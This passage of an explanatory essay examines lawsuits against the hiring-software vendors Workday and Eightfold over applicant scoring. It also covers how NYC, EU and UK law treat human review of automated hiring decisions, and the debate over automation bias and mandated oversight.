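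Suppose a 55-year-old applies to two employers. The first uses Candidate Skills Match and a relocation rule. The second uses Spotlight and another vendor's personality test. Both reject her, but the relocation rule at the first or the personality test at the second could have been enough on its own to rule her out. The two tools at either employer might also have screened out the same people, as in the earlier example of overlapping tools. Even if both employers used the same Workday feature, one recruiter might read every application and the other only the top-rated ones.

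Lin answered in 2025 that a shared practice can have a provable overall effect even if it does less harm in some places than in others. She cited a case about promotions at Costco, in which the court accepted nationwide figures although some regions showed no sign of discrimination. The comparison is imperfect because Costco is one company, while Workday's customers are thousands of separate ones. Lin did not decide whether Workday's system works in a unified way, and said she would consider evidence on this later.

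Relying on an overall effect is also risky for the plaintiffs. If Workday's tools disadvantage older people only in some jobs, combining thousands of jobs could hide the effect, as it did in the pymetrics data. Separate cases about those jobs might produce stronger statistical evidence, but few rejected applicants could afford to bring one.

### Evidence that could separate the software from the recruiter

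Rejection times are the easiest evidence for applicants to collect, but they don't show what made the decision. A rejection two minutes after an application probably means that nobody read it, but the cause could still be a simple rule set by the employer. Workday says customers can also delay automatic rejections, so an email sent at 3 p.m. three days later doesn't prove that a person was involved. One sent at 3 a.m. may have come from a recruiter in another time zone, and Workday complained that several plaintiffs had given neither their own time zone nor the employer's.

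Configuration records can rule out AI features as the cause of a rejection if the employer had them all switched off. Workday told the court in 2025 that it can see which customers have enabled the features. In its latest filings, it says the plaintiffs describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

Most of the employers that these people complained about weren't using the features, which is a good reason not to infer bias from rejection alone. But it doesn't show that the features are harmless. Most applications fail, and the people who join a lawsuit like this are mostly those who failed repeatedly. A more useful comparison would cover all applicants and test whether older people's chances, relative to younger people's, fell when an employer switched a feature on.

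With scores and outcomes for every applicant, an analyst could estimate how much of a gap came from the software. Suppose 60% of younger applicants and 45% of older ones get a high rating, and recruiters advance 20% of people with high ratings and 2% of the rest, whatever their age. Then 12.8% of younger applicants and 10.1% of older ones advance. The recruiters treat people with the same rating equally, so the gap comes from the ratings or from real differences in skill that the ratings reflect. If recruiters ignored the ratings and advanced 10% of each group, there would be no gap, however biased the ratings were. If they advanced fewer older people than younger ones with the same rating, they would be adding to the gap.

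It would also help the court to know whether recruiters opened an application before rejecting it, and whether the rating was on the screen when they did. To tell whether recruiters relied on the rating or simply agreed with it, the court would need decisions that the same recruiters made with the feature switched off.

The plaintiffs have had trouble getting this evidence. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over the results of its bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, ruling that Workday did not control the data even though its contracts let it release the data under a court order. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday instead, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court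 Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*.

The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's reports to the government about its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools in its hiring. One set, the EEO-1 reports, counts employees by race, sex and type of job but not by age, so it will be of little use for the age claim.

Workday now says that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people, that the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include age, and that their expert declined to give an opinion on causation. These are serious gaps in the plaintiffs' case, but they don't show that the software treats older people fairly.

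Even with the missing records, age would be hard to measure. Lin suggested estimating it from graduation dates, but Mobley sometimes left these off his résumé to stop employers working out his age. Another plaintiff's résumé, which showed a degree from 2015 and no job before 2017, could easily belong to someone in their early thirties. If the software disadvantaged these applicants because of their age, it must have used other information in their applications.

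### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

In a second lawsuit, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik try to avoid most of these problems by suing under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law best known for regulating credit reports. The defendant is Eightfold AI, a vendor whose customers include Microsoft and PayPal. The plaintiffs' *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* alleges that Eightfold collects information about applicants from sources such as social media and scores their "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5. It also alleges that employers typically review only highly ranked candidates and often discard the others unread.

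The law defines a consumer report broadly, including information about someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics that a consumer reporting agency supplies for use in employment decisions. An agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates such information for others for a fee. If Eightfold's scores are consumer reports, the company has to make certain disclosures, and applicants must be able to see their reports and dispute errors.

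Suppose Eightfold gives two applicants a score of 2. One recruiter rejects the first applicant because of the score, and another rejects the second without looking at it. In a discrimination case, that difference could determine whether the second applicant gets compensation. Under the credit reporting law, both can complain that Eightfold supplied a report about them without letting them check it. The law's definition of a report covers information "used or expected to be used" as a factor in hiring, so they don't have to prove that the score caused the rejection. They also don't have to show that any group did worse than another. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law* adds that the law's duties can apply whether a recruiter or a model makes the decision.

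Kistler and Bhaumik may still have to show some harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people whose misleading credit files had never gone to a third party could not sue for damages in federal court. Kistler and Bhaumik may therefore need evidence that employers received their scores, but this is much easier to prove than what a recruiter did with the scores.

The harder question is whether the law covers Eightfold. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company says that it is not a consumer reporting agency and that it makes software for employers to use internally, which analyses information applicants provide. This defence looks fairly strong if the software uses only the application and the employer's own records, but weaker if Eightfold adds data from elsewhere, as the plaintiffs allege. The plaintiffs cite 2024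 guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that supports this distinction, but the bureau withdrew the guidance in 2025.

The case began in a California state court and is now in federal court. Eightfold asked the court to dismiss it in April 2026. In October, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described it as a test of whether scoring tools fall under the credit reporting law.

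If the plaintiffs win, applicants could find mistakes they now have no way of discovering. The payroll applicant whose five years of experience the parser recorded as two could ask for a correction, but she could not learn from her report whether a recruiter had relied on the mistake. Neither court has ruled on how recruiters used the scores, and the plaintiffs in both cases could win without proving automation bias. Workday could be liable for discriminatory ratings even if recruiters checked them carefully, and Eightfold could be liable for failing to disclose an accurate score.

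## Laws that depend on what the human does

The judge's test in the Workday case depends on what the software does, but several laws depend on what a person does with its output. Under these laws, an employer's duties can change when a recruiter starts reviewing scores. New York City, the European Union and the United Kingdom have different rules for when human involvement changes those duties.

### "Substantially assist or replace"

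New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor calculate its impact ratios by sex and race every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

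The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the city's law on automated hiring tools to three situations: the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a recruiter's judgement. Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives the example of an employer that uses AI to analyse a candidate's voice and body language but gives equal weight to a couple of other factors, and so is not covered by the law.

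Criteria with equal formal weight can have unequal influence on a ranking. For example, an employer might add up a software score and a recruiter's ratings of the résumé and the cover letter, each out of ten. If the recruiter gives nearly everyone a 7 or 8 for both documents while the software's scores run from 1 to 10, the software largely determines the ranking. The employer can still conclude that the law doesn't apply, because no criterion has more weight than another.

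A final human review doesn't always exempt an employer from the law. The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that screening counts as an employment decision. If software alone rejects everyone who scores below 50, the employer has relied solely on the software's output to reject them, however carefully a recruiter reads the other applications. The law doesn't cover searches for people who have not yet applied, so it wouldn't cover a list like the one at Jobindex.

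*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 auditors and other experts and on public comments on the rule. Civil society groups, including some of the researchers, had often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" condition because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry groups wanted to keep it. Under this condition, two employers can use the same model from the same vendor and reach different conclusions about whether they need an audit.

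### What 391 employers published

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audits and notices as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The searches took place in late 2023, about four months after enforcement began.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
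| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These counts don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may have an audit it hasn't published. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere.

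The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. Some employers may also have emailed notices to people after they applied, which the students could not see because they did not apply.

Employers have a reason to read the definition narrowly, because publishing a poor impact ratio could help someone bring a discrimination lawsuit. A lawsuit can cost far more than the maximum fine for one continuing violation, which is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

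### What the published audits measure

Wright and colleagues found nine impact ratios below 0.8 among the 386 in the published reports. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected 116 audits and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. These results may be consistent because an audit with many ratios has many chances to include a low one. If 2.3% of ratios are below 0.8, as in the first study, and the ratios are independent, about half of audits with 30 ratios each would contain at least one low ratio.

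A low ratio may also reflect a very small group, and a high one may be wrong because many applicants don't state their race or sex. Some of this information was missing in 83% of the audits. Suppose 50% of men and 45% of 100 women pass, giving women a ratio of 0.9, but the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women who failed, women's pass rate would be 30% and their ratio 0.6. Using this worst case for each group, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that people with missing information belonged to each group in the same proportions as everyone else.

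Some audits contained little evidence about real applicants. About 16% of the reports used test data, which the law allows when an employer has too few records. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Employers can also pool their data with other employers' data, even from different kinds of job. Bommasani and colleagues found at pymetrics that pooling can hide adverse impact at individual positions.

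For tools that give scores, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could pass this test even if nearly all of the top 5% are men. The audit also doesn't measure how closely recruiters follow the scores, even though their reliance on the scores determines whether the employer needs an audit.

The law doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool that performs badly, though other discrimination laws still apply. It also doesn't require vendors to help with audits, and Sharma and Molamohammadi note that a vendor can decline by citing trade secrets.

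### Weak enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the department.

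The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. These could reveal more than a published audit, because an investigator could watch a recruiter use the score. But enforcement still relies heavily on complaints, and applicants can't easily tell whether a score outweighed the other criteria.

Illinois avoids this problem. Amendments to its human rights law, in force since January 2026, require notice of AI use and prohibit discriminatory uses in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The amendments don't exempt an employer that gives the AI's output less weight than another factor.

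### When a score is itself the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An employer can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the applicant gives explicit consent. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, applicants can give their side, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

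An employer might try to avoid these duties by having someone approve each rejection, but guidelines from EU data protection authorities rule out approval that is only a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need fully automated screening to draw up a shortlist. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing employers to use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision.

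The Court of Justice of the European Union extended Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA would not fully explain how it had calculated the person's score, and argued that the bank had made the decision. Workday makes a similar argument about its customers.

The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant could not have got an explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

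It is uncertain how far this judgment applies to hiring. SCHUFA compiled its own information and sold scores to banks, whereas many hiring vendors process applications on an employer's behalf. The employer, not the vendor, would then probably be responsible for the automated decision. The court also did not define "draws strongly" or say how often a recruiter would have to follow a score to meet that standard.

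### Article 14 and automation bias

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" tools however much the employer relies on them. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts CVs for recruitment among these. A vendor can argue that its system is exempt because it does only a minor task, such as preparing files for a person to assess. But the exemption never covers systems that profile people. Most software that scores applicants does this, so adding a human reviewer doesn't exempt it.

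Under Article 14, vendors must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, defined as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

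Awareness alone may not help much, since the warnings Kupfer and colleagues tested did not significantly improve people's choices. The requirement that people can interpret and override the output may matter more, because it could make vendors show the original résumé beside the score. But the article does not set a minimum review time or an acceptable rate of overrides, and it does not require evidence that reviewers catch errors.

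None of these duties applies to hiring software yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The rules for recruitment and other listed uses will now apply from December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The delay is partly because the bodies writing the technical standards missed two deadlines. By October 2026, they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, which covers vendors' quality management.

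The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system affects an important decision about them. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* reports that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems. The right to an explanation is in another chapter, but Section 1 defines which systems are high-risk, so it isn't clear whether applicants can use the right yet.

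Since February 2025, the EU has banned employers from using AI to infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job candidates. An employer can't avoid it by having a recruiter review the results.

### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules on automated decisions, which took effect in February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which includes scoring applicants. The government can add detail through regulations.

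Employers can now generally make solely automated decisions, unless these rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell applicants about any such decision that is significant, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. An employer whose recruiters merely approve scores may therefore be acting lawfully, but only if it admits that the decisions are automated and offers these safeguards.

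The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, says in its AI guidance that reviewers must weigh a recommendation and consider other factors instead of applying it routinely. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. The regulator has also suggested testing reviewers with deliberately misleading data, similar to the planted errors Kupfer and colleagues proposed.

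Besides advising on human reviewers, the regulator has audited companies that supply AI recruitment software. Its November 2024 report on the audits made almost 300 recommendations. Some products let recruiters filter out candidates with protected characteristics, and others guessed gender or ethnicity from a name. A recruiter who carefully reviewed every recommended candidate would not have seen the people such a filter removed.

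### Twenty seconds per application

Suppose a recruiter handles 1,000 applications, of which the software recommends 200. The recruiter spends 20 seconds on each of the 1,000, about five and a half hours in total, and follows the software 95% of the time.

| Law | What matters about the recruiter | Consequence for the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Whether the score outweighs every other criterion or overrules the recruiter's own conclusion | If so, a yearly bias audit, a published summary and notice to applicants |
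| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether the review is meaningful or the decision draws strongly on the score | If the decision counts as automated, the employer needs an exception and must protect applicants' rights |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Whether the recruiter has the competence, training, authority and support to oversee the tool | Oversight duties apply however often the recruiter follows the score |
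| UK data protection law | Whether the recruiter's involvement is meaningful | If not, the decision is usually allowed, but applicants can contest it and get human intervention |

Neither number is conclusive under any of these laws. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters without a tool also took about 20 seconds per application, though those applications were short and tested only one ability. Twenty seconds is more suspicious if each application includes a two-page résumé and a letter. As the earlier example showed, a recruiter can also agree with software 95% of the time without relying on it.

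It matters more which 50 recommendations the recruiter overrode. If the recruiter only overrode recommendations to advance applicants, none of the 800 people with low scores advanced. For them, the result was the same as under an automatic cut-off, even though a person looked at every application. This resembles the SCHUFA case, in which a low score nearly always led to a refusal. If the recruiter instead advanced 40 of the 800, the employer has better evidence of a real review, but 95% of people with low scores were still rejected.

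In New York, the employer could say that the recruiter gives equal weight to the score and the résumé, and the department would have to find evidence against this. In the UK, the employer would be better off with records showing what the recruiter looked at and why they agreed. EU courts have yet to decide whether "draws strongly" depends on how often people follow a score or on whether the score changed their decisions. Article 14 doesn't answer this either. An employer could train its recruiters well and still give them only 20 seconds per application.

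A minimum override rate would be a poor solution. Suppose the tool is right 85% of the time and the employer tells recruiters to disagree more often so that their review looks meaningful. If the recruiters override 100 recommendations at random, they will correct about 15 errors and make about 85 new ones. Regulators would learn more by testing whether recruiters can recognise wrong recommendations.

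### Should the law require human oversight?

One reason to require human oversight is accountability. A recruiter can explain a decision to an applicant or a court, and an employer can't easily blame a vendor for a choice its own employee made. People can also consider context that software misses, such as the reason for a career break. An appeal lets the applicant supply new information. The payroll applicant, for example, could point out the parser's mistake.

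Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, disputes much of this case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't perform the oversight expected of them. He also argues that these policies legitimise flawed tools. A government agency can adopt a questionable algorithm, promise that a person will check it, and then blame that person when something goes wrong.

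Green wrote about governments, but the objection fits hiring well. In the University of Washington experiment, people followed the recommendations whichever group they favoured, so an employer's promise that human review would catch bias would have been false reassurance. The vendor and the recruiter could also blame each other, since one supplied the score and the other made the choice.

Oversight can help, however. Jobindex's recruiters offset some of the skew in the algorithm's recommendations, apparently because they could search for other candidates. Green's objection is strongest against laws that require a person to be present without giving them the time, information or alternatives to disagree. Article 14 partly addresses this objection by making vendors responsible for designing tools that people can oversee, though it leaves open whether they succeed.

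Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, before a democratic body decides whether to approve the algorithm. Private employers have no equivalent body, and a small company couldn't afford its own trial. A regulator could instead require vendors to test their tools with recruiters and publish the results, although these might not hold for an employer with different applicants or other software.

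Another reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish other reasons, including explaining decisions, respecting people's dignity and taking responsibility. They argue that lawmakers should specify which role they want the person to play, because each requires different conditions. A recruiter with 20 seconds per application is unlikely to notice a parsing error, but someone who handles ten appeals a week could open each original résumé. Appeals would help only applicants who know that software assessed them and how to appeal, and most of the students in New York couldn't find a notice even when they looked for one.
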